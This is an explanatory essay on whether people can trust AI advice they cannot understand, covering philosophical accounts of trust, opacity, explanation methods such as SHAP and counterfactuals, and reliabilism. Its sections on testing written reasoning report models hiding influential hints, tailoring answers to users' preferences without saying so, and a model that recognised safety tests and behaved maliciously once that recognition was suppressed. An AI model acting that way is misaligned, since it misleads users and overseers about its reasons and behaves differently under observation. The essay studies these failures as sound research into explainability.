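# Transparency and accountability of AI decisions: can people trust advice whose workings they do not understand?

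## What does it mean to trust an adviser, and why is AI said to fail the test?

Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists who study trust in artificial intelligence mainly ask when people can reasonably act on the output of systems whose workings they do not understand. The question arises because engineers build most of these systems by having a program adjust a very large number of internal values until its outputs fit a set of examples, rather than by writing rules for turning a scan or a list of symptoms into a recommendation. Afterwards, nobody can simply read the reasons for a particular output off those values. Doctors, banks, courts and private individuals seeking advice use such systems all the same.

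In an invented case, a 61-year-old woman has a narrowed spinal canal, and walking hurts her more each month. An operation may end the pain, change nothing, or leave her worse off. A surgeon examines her, studies the scans, asks what she would like to be able to do again, and advises her to have the operation. Some weeks later, the hospital runs her scans and records through an AI system, which gives the same advice. The surgeon and the system have been right about equally often with patients like her. She would go ahead on the surgeon's word alone, but sceptics about AI think she would be wrong to rely on the system's output alone in the same way. Since the advice is the same and the track records are about equal, the sceptics need to explain what makes the difference.

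### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will do what one expects. Tallant's *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017) reports that the philosopher Katherine Hawley, following Richard Holton, used the word in this way. People rely on chairs, bus timetables and each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes up Holton's point that relying on something only requires making plans that depend on it, so a patient can rely on a surgeon and still have doubts.

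Trust is narrower than reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) describes shoppers who must keep buying from the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves. They may rely on other people's fear of the new security guards, but they no longer trust those people. Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by the reaction that failure deserves. Someone who trusts another person can be betrayed, whereas Kant's neighbours only relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them or even let them down.

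The same test applies in a hospital. If the scanner breaks down, the patient loses a morning but has not been betrayed. If she learns that her surgeon never looked at the scans, she has grounds to feel betrayed and can demand an explanation or an apology. A bad result alone does not justify that reaction, because a careful surgeon can also be unlucky.

Trust is more than confident reliance on another person. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The client has good reason to rely on the adviser but does not trust him. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, contrasts a thief, who plans a burglary around the hours when a homeowner leaves and returns, with a chronically ill man, who turns to the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. Both men rely on another person, perhaps with equal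 confidence, but only the patient trusts the person he relies on.

Trust also involves giving up some control. As a first approximation, Baier defines it as accepting that another person could harm us through ill will or a lack of good will, while not expecting them to. She adds that the trusted person usually has some discretion in how to look after what is in their care. In surgery, for example, the patient is under anaesthetic and cannot watch what happens, and the surgeon must decide things that nobody discussed beforehand. The trust is limited in scope, since a patient who trusts a surgeon with her spine may not trust the same surgeon with money.

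Trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness consists of the properties that make someone deserve trust. People can trust someone who does not deserve it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate, give the example of Zholia Alemi, whose patients very likely trusted her although she practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification. Prejudice can also keep people from trusting someone who deserves it. Good intentions are not enough to make someone trustworthy. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, points to the terribly nice person who cannot refuse a request, takes on too much and then does a slapdash job.

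Durán and Pozzi define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", a phrase they take from Hawley. Philosophers disagree about what this factor is.

For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on her goodwill toward you, rather than on her habits, fear or indifference. On this account, a patient can rely on a surgeon who operates carefully only because she fears a lawsuit, but has no reason to trust her.

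Karen Jones once defended a goodwill account of trust, but she came to think that "goodwill" is too narrow if it means friendly feeling and empty if it covers every decent motive. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, she replaces it with responsiveness. On this account, a person is trustworthy for someone in a given domain if she is competent there and would treat the fact that the other is counting on her as a compelling reason to act. Someone who acts from fear fails this test too, because she responds to the prospect of punishment and stops once that prospect is gone.

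Hawley's extra factor is commitment. In the definition Tallant discusses, the patient trusts the surgeon to operate carefully if the patient thinks the surgeon is committed to doing so and relies on the surgeon to honour that commitment. The surgeon's motive does not matter. Commitments can be explicit or come with a role, such as that of a doctor.

Hawley's account has the advantage of identifying cases where neither trust nor distrust is appropriate. A colleague who never agreed to remind anyone about meetings breaks no commitment by staying silent. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* gives the example of a doctor who has no commitment to prescribe opioids. He does not deserve distrust for suggesting another treatment, but he would if he stopped working for the patient's health. A patient can therefore go wrong by expecting the wrong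 things of a doctor, as Hawley (2015) also argues in *Trust and distrust between patient and doctor*.

The three accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same surgeon. Suppose she dislikes the patient but operates impeccably out of professional pride. Hawley can call her trustworthy, since she keeps her commitment. Jones can too, provided her pride makes her take the patient's dependence on her seriously. On Baier's account, she clearly qualifies only if we stretch "goodwill" to cover conscientious work for someone she dislikes.

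Each of these accounts has problems. People trust strangers without presuming goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Responsiveness requires the trusted person to know that someone is counting on her, but Baier allows that people can be trusted without knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a counterexample to Hawley's account from Andrew Kirton. A sailor struggling in the water trusted his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save the officers first, because the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. He felt betrayed when the rescuers kept to the commitment. Tallant also challenges the general formula by pointing out that one can trust a friend to water the plants and still ask somebody else, for unrelated reasons. Similarly, the patient could trust the surgeon completely and decline the operation because she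 would rather live with the pain. Tallant would still count this as trust if the patient believes that she could rely on the surgeon when called upon.

Some writers see no extra factor. Diego Gambetta, whom Jones quotes in order to reject his view, defines trust as a level of subjective probability that another agent will perform a certain action. Applied to machines, this definition means that the patient trusts the system as soon as she thinks its advice is likely enough to be right, and most of the dispute about AI disappears. Jones objects that the definition does not distinguish between fear, habit, vanity and goodwill, and so does not explain why people do what others rely on them to do. Whether she is right matters because much of the case against trusting AI depends on the extra factor.

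### Opacity, transparency, explanation and accountability

Four further terms come up constantly in the debate, and writers do not always keep them apart.

A decision process is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know the steps that matter. Opacity therefore depends on the person, so a billing program may be opaque to the customer but clear to its programmer. But Durán and Pozzi point out that no person or group, even its programmers, could halt a deep neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, and claim full knowledge of its state at that moment.

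Transparency is the availability of information about how a system works, or about how people built, tested and used it. A hospital might be able to inspect a program's workings but not see the company's test results, or the reverse.

An explanation is an account, given to a particular person, of why a system produced one output and not another. In the operation case, the explanation might be that the narrowing at two points in the spine counted in favour of surgery, the patient's weak heart counted against it, and the narrowing weighed more. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. It can also be a plausible story that fits the output but has little to do with how the system produced it.

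Accountability is a relation between people in which someone must explain and justify her conduct to others, who can question her, judge her and impose consequences. It differs from liability, the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, which can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy. It also differs from transparency, because a company could publish all its code and still have nobody who answers patients' questions.

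What a person needs to know about an AI system depends on their role. A hospital doctor who must decide whether to pass on the system's recommendation is a user of its advice, and she needs to know when that advice is likely to be wrong for her patient. Her aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

The patient is the person affected. She needs reasons she can weigh against her own wishes, a way to object, and somebody to turn to if things go badly, but she may have no use for technical detail. The hospital's safety officer oversees the system, so he needs its error rates over thousands of patients, information about its training data, and the power to switch it off. He hardly needs the reasons for this one recommendation. These roles can overlap. A patient who types her symptoms into a chatbot at home is both user and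 affected person, often with no doctor in between.

### The argument against trusting AI

The author of *Caveat Usor*, a short paper on trust in AI, divides the debate into two camps. "Trust enthusiasts" want developers to build trustworthy AI and think that people can and should trust it once they have; the European Commission's expert group took this line in its ethics guidelines of 2019. "Trust sceptics" reply that trust holds only between persons, and that with machines one should speak of reliance. Other critics start from opacity. von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, asks how people can trust a system to make decisions on their behalf when its way of deciding is unintelligible to them. Put together, these worries make one argument:

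1. It is reasonable to trust an adviser only if one understands how the adviser reached the decision.
2. It is reasonable only if someone is responsible for the advice.
3. It is reasonable only if the adviser has insight into the person advised.
4. It is reasonable only if the adviser has a personal stake, that is, something to lose if the advice proves bad.
5. An AI system supplies none of these things.
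6. So it is not reasonable to trust an AI system's advice.

Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* gives a popular version of the understanding condition. A child runs into the road, and a self-driving car must either hit the child or swerve and crash, perhaps injuring its passengers. A human driver could later explain the choice using norms that other people share, which supports trust. Nobody can find such an explanation by looking through the car's trillions of parameters, the internal values set by training. In the operation case, the patient can ask the surgeon why she should not wait another year.

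Hatherley argues that trusting a doctor places an obligation on the doctor, who is to blame if she fails to meet it. If an AI system misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, people hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible, and it seems misguided to blame the system. But the responsibility condition is ambiguous. Hatherley wants the adviser itself to be responsible, whereas the premise as stated requires only that someone be responsible, and that could be the hospital.

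The demand for insight is clearest in Jones's account. A trustworthy person has to notice that someone is counting on her and understand what for, which takes some sensitivity to other people. The surgeon asked the patient what she hoped to do again. The operation may be worth its risks if she wanted to walk to the shops, but perhaps no operation will let her run marathons. According to the sceptic, a system that works from scans and records does not understand what the patient hopes for.

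The surgeon also has a personal stake, since she can lose her reputation or her licence and will worry about her mistakes. The closest philosophical support for requiring such a stake comes from Russell Hardin, who held that trustworthy people count others' interests as part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. Hatherley quotes his remark that he would not, in the usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton, even one programmed to serve his interests. Sceptics cannot simply add Hardin's view to Baier's account or Jones's, because both hold that self-interest alone justifies at most reliance, not trust.

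Critics also draw conclusions of different strengths. Hatherley accepts that AI systems can be reliable and that people can rely on them, and he prefers the term "reliable AI". On his view, the patient might reasonably have the operation on the system's recommendation, as long as she does not think she is trusting it. Other critics conclude that she should not act on advice whose reasoning nobody can follow. This stronger claim needs more support, because an argument about what trust requires does not by itself show that reliance without trust is a mistake.

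The argument presents each condition as necessary, so it succeeds unless a defender of trust in AI can answer all four. A more cautious sceptic could say that each condition only makes trust more reasonable, so that an adviser with little insight might compensate by being fully answerable. The argument would then not settle the matter outright, and people would have to weigh how much each condition counts in a given case.

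In either form, one can resist each condition by denying that trust needs it or by claiming that AI can supply it. For instance, computational reliabilists hold that evidence of a reliable process can justify belief in its output without an understanding of the steps, while other researchers try to build systems that explain themselves. Someone might say that trust does not require the adviser to be responsible, or that the hospital's responsibility is enough. Insight into the patient's aims may be unnecessary if she can state them herself, or a system may be able to draw them out of her in conversation. Perhaps an adviser with nothing to lose can still deserve trust, or perhaps the company that sells the system has enough to lose on its behalf.

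Anyone who replies that AI can meet a condition for trust has to show that actual systems can do so. Replying instead that trust doesn't require the condition means accepting the same for people, for example that the patient could reasonably trust a surgeon who had nothing at all to lose.

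## What is hidden in an AI decision, and what can an explanation show?

The argument against trusting AI starts from a lack of understanding. The patient with the narrowed spine does not understand how the hospital's system arrived at its advice. There are several possible reasons for this, and some have nothing to do with AI.

The company that sells an AI system may keep its workings secret, but a court or regulator could order it to disclose them. If the company has published everything, a patient who can't read computer code could ask someone who can. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished these two obstacles from a third, which remains even for a skilled reader with full access. She attributed it to a mismatch between machine learning's mathematical optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the way people reason and attach meanings to things. Creel, in *Transparency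 in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of training and adopts Burrell's diagnosis of the third obstacle.

Buijsman (2026) points out in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that people have access to every operation in a neural network, but there are too many to survey and no single one has a meaning that a reader could easily interpret. A tax authority's software may also have more lines than anybody could read in a career, but a programmer wrote each line for a purpose, and a team could share the reading. A team could also divide up a neural network's operations, but its members would still struggle to interpret each one.

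The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning the steps that matter. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Publishing a document or taking a course can end ordinary opacity, but not essential opacity. Humphreys thinks that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations.

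What counts as "relevant" depends on the person. Humphreys gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If the hospital doctor only needs to know which patients the system tends to get wrong, most of its internal arithmetic may be irrelevant to her, which would make the system less opaque to her than its size suggests.

Other philosophers dispute where the limit lies. Creel objects that speed is irrelevant, since even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet anyone can check it afterwards in the logs. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from human limitations at all.

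### Why the numbers are not an explanation

The perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958, shows how a network computes. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs one if the sum exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Suppose a perceptron recommends back surgery when the sum exceeds 2, with a weight of 3 for severe narrowing and −2 for a weak heart. A patient with severe narrowing scores 3, so it recommends surgery. If she also has a weak heart, she scores 1, so it doesn't. Anyone can see the reasons for the decision because each weight applies to a named fact.

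A modern network has many layers of such units, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. After the first layer, units receive numbers from other units rather than named facts such as "weak heart", and the weights are set by training rather than by a programmer. Someone with full access could still take the patient's scan, write down the value of every unit, and arrive at the system's recommendation. Creel grants that this is possible, at least for smaller networks. But that person would still not know how much each unit contributed to the result or why the network gets such cases right, and could not predict the output for the next patient without repeating the whole calculation.

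Humphreys quotes a comparison by the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and nobody would know where to look in it for turbulence or temperature. The tape would be complete and correct, but it would not contain the concepts people use when they ask about water.

Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The engineers had every weight in the system, but no single weight showed that it would make this mistake. Buijsman uses the case to show that engineers generally find such mistakes through extensive testing, because they do not understand the system well enough to foresee them.

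Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule the program uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that rule. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. Someone can have any one without the others. Cosmologists, for example, knew which function two standard software packages computed, but found errors in the code only when they compared the packages' results. Telescopes on high-altitude balloons can run correct code for a correct algorithm and still return corrupt data, because cosmic rays flip bits in their memory.

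A neural network involves two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the network has learned. Engineers usually know the training algorithm very well, but Creel argues that they don't understand the learned one. The hospital can still benefit from the other forms of transparency. If a technician uploaded the wrong patient's scan, the record of that run will show the mistake, and anyone can then see that the advice is worthless without understanding the network.

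### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender scores each applicant and approves those who score 45 or more. A missed payment and a short credit history both lower the score.

| Applicant | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 60 | Approved |
| Missed payment only | 50 | Approved |
| Short credit history only | 55 | Approved |
| Both | 30 | Refused |

An applicant with both problems asks why the lender refused her.

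If the table is the lender's entire model, she can read it. She sees her own row and everyone else's, and that the two problems together take off 30 points, although separately they take off only 10 and 5. Some other models are also simple enough to read, such as short lists of points or small decision trees, which lead the reader through a few yes-or-no questions. Creel discusses the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's test for such models, which is that a person should be able to work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. The lender's four-row table passes, but a table for twenty yes-or-no facts would fail because it would have more than a million rows, even though each row would be just as easy to read.

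When nobody can read the model, a common substitute is feature attribution, which divides the result among the inputs. One widely used method, SHAP, applies a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. It starts from an applicant with no problems, adds the refused applicant's problems one at a time, and measures how far the score falls at each step. Since the size of each fall depends on the order, SHAP averages each problem's effect over every possible order.

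If the missed payment comes first, the score falls from 60 to 50, and the short history then takes it from 50 to 30. If the short history comes first, the score falls from 60 to 55, and the missed payment then takes it from 55 to 30. The missed payment thus costs 10 points in one order and 25 in the other, and the short history costs 20 and 5:

- Missed payment: (−10 − 25) / 2 = −17.5
- Short credit history: (−5 − 20) / 2 = −12.5

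The two attributions add up to −30, which is the change from 60 to 30. The method assigns each problem half of the extra 15 points lost when they occur together. With ten factors there would be more than 3.6 million orders, so software usually estimates the average.

LIME, another attribution method, needs no access to the inside of the model. It runs the model on many variations of one case, then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs near that case. Creel describes its use on systems that diagnose illnesses such as flu or food poisoning from patients' records. For images, attribution methods usually produce a heatmap, which colours the areas that mattered most to the output.

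A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. The refused applicant would have scored 55 without the missed payment and 50 without the short history, so removing either problem alone would have led to approval. For a larger model, a program searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. The developer has to decide how to compare the sizes of changes, such as whether one more year of credit history is a bigger change than one fewer missed payment.

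Both explanations of the refusal are correct, but confusing them can mislead people. The attributions divide up the gap between this applicant and one with no problems, while the counterfactuals show what would have got her the loan. The applicant might take the −12.5 for her short history to mean that a longer history would raise her score from 30 to 42.5, still short of the 45 she needs, and give up. A longer history would in fact raise it to 50, which is enough for the loan.

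Neither explanation shows whether these are good reasons to refuse a loan. The bank may have recorded the missed payment by mistake, and the history may be short only because she recently moved to the country. Creel's example of courts that use computer-generated risk scores is more serious. Some of these scores count prior arrests, and the arrest figures are skewed where the police arrest one racial group more readily than another for the same conduct. An attribution could correctly show that a defendant's three arrests raised his score, but it would not show the skew.

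Researchers can also study a network's internals by recording its activations (the values of its units while it processes an input) and looking for patterns that correspond to a concept. Then they alter a pattern and check whether the output changes as expected. Without this last step, they might mistake a pattern that merely accompanies an output for one that helps produce it.

Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, offer another kind of explanation: many write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. The model produces text piece by piece, using everything it has written so far as input for the next piece, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But much of the computation behind each piece doesn't appear in the text. The patient who asks a chatbot about her spine therefore gets reasons she can read, but she cannot tell whether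 they include everything that shaped the advice.

### Checking an explanation against the system

Anyone can check whether an explanation is faithful to the lender's four-row table, but there is normally no independent record of a large network's true reasons to compare an explanation with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. They also describe a trade-off that no method can avoid. The most faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, which nobody could grasp, but every simplification leaves something out.

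Although agreement among several methods would be some evidence that they are right, methods can give different results without any of them being wrong. The calculation above compared the refused applicant with someone who has no problems, but she could equally be compared with the average applicant. If the lender's customers are spread evenly over the four rows, the average score is 48.75, and the same Shapley rule gives −10.6 for the missed payment and −8.1 for the short history. If two consultants gave the applicant these two sets of numbers without saying which comparison they had used, she would conclude that at least one set was wrong.

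Schuster and Boge accept agreement between different methods as a criterion for a trustworthy explanation, but only if each method has first given consistent results in relevantly similar cases. Otherwise all the methods might agree on the same wrong answer. An explanation that passes both tests can still be wrong, since a method can make the same error consistently and other methods can share its flaw.

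Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who defend computational reliabilism, make the more radical argument that explanations lead to a regress. A heatmap comes from another program, so a user needs a reason to believe that this program represents the network correctly. If she looks for that reason in a further explanation, she faces the same question again. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that the regress stops with some methods. A heatmap correctly marks areas on which the output depended, and a counterfactual correctly identifies a change that alters the result, though both are incomplete. If the heatmap highlights a shovel in a photograph, the network may have responded to the shovel's colour, its shape, or some combination for which people have no word.

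Buijsman's reply works best for counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the system can enter the altered application and see the result. It is weaker for LIME's weighted sums, which may fit the network badly, and it doesn't help at all with written reasoning.

### Tests of written reasoning

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that favours one answer, such as a remark that a professor prefers option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Because they planted the hint themselves, they have a known cause to check the reasoning against, which attribution methods lack.

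In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), these models rarely mentioned using the hints that had influenced them. The same paper reports a follow-up by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of the hint as well as a language model that read the whole text did, and probes applied after the reasoning did better.

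Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, ran a larger and stricter test on 15 models whose weights anyone can download. Their cues indicated what the user would like to hear, for example by showing that a person asking about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees was liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material the model received from a tool, such as a search of the user's email. It was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw information from which the model had to infer it. Of the 5,100 samples, 100 contained no cue and served as a comparison.

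Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to record a decision to tailor the answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. They counted only cases in which the same model had not committed to either side when the cue was absent. Overall, 43% to 58% of the answers followed the cue, depending on how it was delivered.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the cue than when it was explicit. The gap between user and tool cues ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The eleven models that Gema and colleagues tested on the cues alone identified the preferred side more than 80% of the time, so failure to read the cues does not explain these differences. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help, and changed the gap between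 user and tool cues by at most 7 points.

The exact rates should be treated with some caution because language models did the judging, and a second judge confirmed the pattern but gave higher rates for every model. The measure also does not show whether the written reasoning caused the answer. The pattern still matters for medical advice, because a system that reads a patient's records gets most of its information from files rather than from her question, and in this study the written reasoning was least complete for information from files.

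Because the text alone is a poor guide to whether reasoning is faithful, Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, examined the model's internal activations as it wrote. They compared the activations for pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning on the same questions and trained a classifier on the differences. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. Guessing scores 0.5. Across five sets of questions, the classifier averaged 0.749 on one model and 0.737 on another. A language model that judged only the text averaged 0.575 on the first model.

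In the comparison, the activations for faithful texts stayed close to words from the context of the question, and words about checking grew stronger towards the end. In unfaithful texts, the context faded early, and words for explaining and reporting took over. But a balanced accuracy of about 0.74 means that the classifier still misjudges roughly a quarter of cases, and it could only learn from examples that someone had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. A hospital could use it to pick out suspicious reasoning for review, but could hardly use it to certify that the reasons given for a piece of advice were the real ones.

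### Tests of reading a network's internals

Some recent methods try to turn activations, which are long lists of numbers, directly into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model at Anthropic. One copy receives an activation and describes it in ordinary English. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, on the idea that if the activation can be recovered from a description, the description must contain the information in it.

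Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", the model Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned the edited text back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the activation. In about half of the attempts, the new line ended differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". An early version of the model had also answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had treated the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

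These checks matter more than the descriptions, because the descriptions also include things that are made up. For example, a description of a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, 64% of the claims about a text's theme in Anthropic's descriptions of Opus 4.6 were plausible, but only 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details were. A claim counted as plausible if it was true of the text the model was reading, which is easier to check than what the model did with that text.

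The post also reports an experiment that casts doubt on the reward. Before the main training, the two copies learn from another model's guesses about what the activations contain. The experimenters had that model supply false guesses, then ran the main training as usual on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The resulting pair reconstructed the activations almost as well as a normally trained pair, accounting for 68% of their variation compared with 70%, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even for the normal pair, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is true. The failure may be milder in larger systems, since the experiment used an older model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and Anthropic's own descriptions were far more plausible.

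Anthropic researchers took a more modest approach in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, which Wang and colleagues used for their classifier, gives a ranked list of the words that an activation makes more likely, rather than full sentences. It does this by estimating, for each layer of a network, how a small change in the activations would affect the model's later words, on average over a thousand texts. When a Claude model counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instructions nor the answer.

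The lens can also detect more important things. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared when the model seemed to have recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. But the researchers call the lens approximate and incomplete. It mostly finds concepts that fit into one word or part of a word, and its output for roughly the first third of the network is largely uninterpretable. A list of words also doesn't show how a system reached its decision. If "heart" and "risk" came up while a system considered the patient's operation, her doctor would know that the heart had played some part, but not whether the system had given it enough weight.

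### Readable models instead of explanations

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, developers should build models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She sees an after-the-fact explanation as a second, simpler model of the first. If it always agreed with the original, nobody would need the original. But whenever the two disagree, the explanation is wrong, and the person affected cannot tell whether that has happened in her case.

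The lender's table shows how this can happen. The weighted sum that best fits all four rows starts at 63.75 and subtracts 17.5 for a missed payment and 12.5 for a short history. It is 3.75 points off in every row, but it predicts all four decisions correctly at the threshold of 45, so a user would take it for an accurate account of the lender's decisions. If the lender raises the threshold to 48, an applicant with only a missed payment still gets her loan, because she scores 50, but the weighted sum gives her 46.25 and wrongly predicts a refusal.

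Rudin's argument is strongest against approximations of this kind. The lender can verify a counterfactual by running the original model again, without a second model. But someone still has to choose which counterfactual to give. In the lending case there are two, and a lender who mentions only the missed payment tells the applicant the truth but leaves out the problem that time alone would solve. If the applicant had the full table, she wouldn't depend on the lender's choice.

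Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate and would therefore expose patients and borrowers to more mistakes. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for data that come as a list of meaningful facts, such as credit records or criminal histories. Buijsman (2026) cites four studies from 2020 to 2022 that found no clear inverse relation between accuracy and explainability. This evidence counts against a general law, but it does not guarantee that a readable model can match an opaque one at every task. For example, the individual pixels in a scan mean nothing by themselves, and no readable model comes close to a large language model at giving open-ended advice in conversation.

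Rudin therefore proposed a rule that does not depend on a general answer: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. Under this rule, a lender with two facts and four possible scores would have to use the table. The hospital could keep its system for reading spines only as long as nobody had built a readable one that was right as often.

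## Does trust require understanding, or can testing replace it?

When no readable system performs as well as the opaque one, the hospital cannot get a complete and faithful account of the reasons for the advice, but it can count how often the advice is right. Philosophers disagree about whether such a count can replace understanding.

### Why a good record may not be enough

According to von Eschenbach, a trustworthy person is competent and acts on behalf of the person who trusts her. He argues that nobody can judge whether she does so without some insight into how and why she acts. He gives the example of an investor who is strongly committed to fighting climate change. If the broker knows this and still puts the investor's money into fossil fuel companies, the investor can feel betrayed even when the investment makes a good return.

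Von Eschenbach asks only for the reasons behind a particular decision, in a form that lets the person affected see whether they fit her interests. He does not ask for a full description of the machine's workings, just as a full description of a doctor's brain would not help anyone decide whether to trust her. His example of a system without such reasons is Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers applied to the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler programs did, but the researchers could not explain to a patient which factors had put her at risk.

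The broker example supports von Eschenbach less than it seems to, because the investor could discover the problem by reading a list of his shares, without knowing the broker's reasons. The good returns misled him only because he also cared about something he had not measured. But to measure everything he cares about, he would have to think of it all in advance. The patient with the narrowed spine is unlikely to ask whether the hospital's system favours operations that bring in more money. If it did so only in borderline cases, where operating and waiting work out about equally well, its success rate would not reveal the bias, but a faithful account of its reasons might.

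People also find it hard to foresee where a system will fail if they don't understand how it works. Tesla's engineers, for example, did not foresee that their software would mistake the moon for a traffic light. More testing finds many such failures, but not all of them. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people in serious danger.

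Testing the model on more records of the same kind would have made the mistake look correct, because those records contained the same pattern. The researchers noticed it because they could read the model. Researchers on an earlier project on the same problem had decided against using a more accurate neural network on patients, since it might have contained similar patterns that nobody could see. This case is a better argument for understanding than the broker example. A trial in which the model decided who went home would also have exposed the mistake, but only by harming patients.

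### Reliability without insight

Computational reliabilists argue that people can be justified in believing a result without following the steps that led to it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, compare computer simulations with mathematics. Nobody can inspect every whole number, yet mathematicians prove statements about all of them with general methods such as proof by induction. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation either, and if believing its results required this, scientists would have to give up most simulations. Durán and Formanek therefore look outside the computation for reasons to trust its results.

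They build on process reliabilism, a theory that counts a belief as justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Someone who recognises a friend's voice on the phone can know who is calling without knowing how her own hearing works. For computers, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable. The hospital could apply them to its system as follows:

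- **Verification and validation:** engineers check that the program carries out the computation they intended, and doctors compare its advice with how patients actually fared.
- **Robustness analysis:** engineers vary the assumptions and inputs, for example by using scans from a different machine, and see whether the advice stays the same when it should.
- **History of successful and unsuccessful implementations:** the hospital finds out how the same methods have performed elsewhere.
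- **Expert knowledge:** people who know about spines, statistics and software take part in building the system and judging its results.

Durán and Jongsma extended this view to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that such evidence can justify believing that a result is correct, but that a doctor needs more than a correct result to justify acting on it. Some commentators objected that reliability is necessary for trust but not sufficient. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list this worry among the most prominent. If trust includes an expectation of goodwill, the commentators are clearly right. But the patient first has to decide whether to act on the advice, and for that she may only need reasons to rely on it.

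Past success is only part of the evidence that an algorithm is reliable. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) calls an algorithm reliable if it would usually give correct results over a suitable range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet. He groups the indicators under technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts and theories, and scrutiny by communities that debate, test and replicate results.

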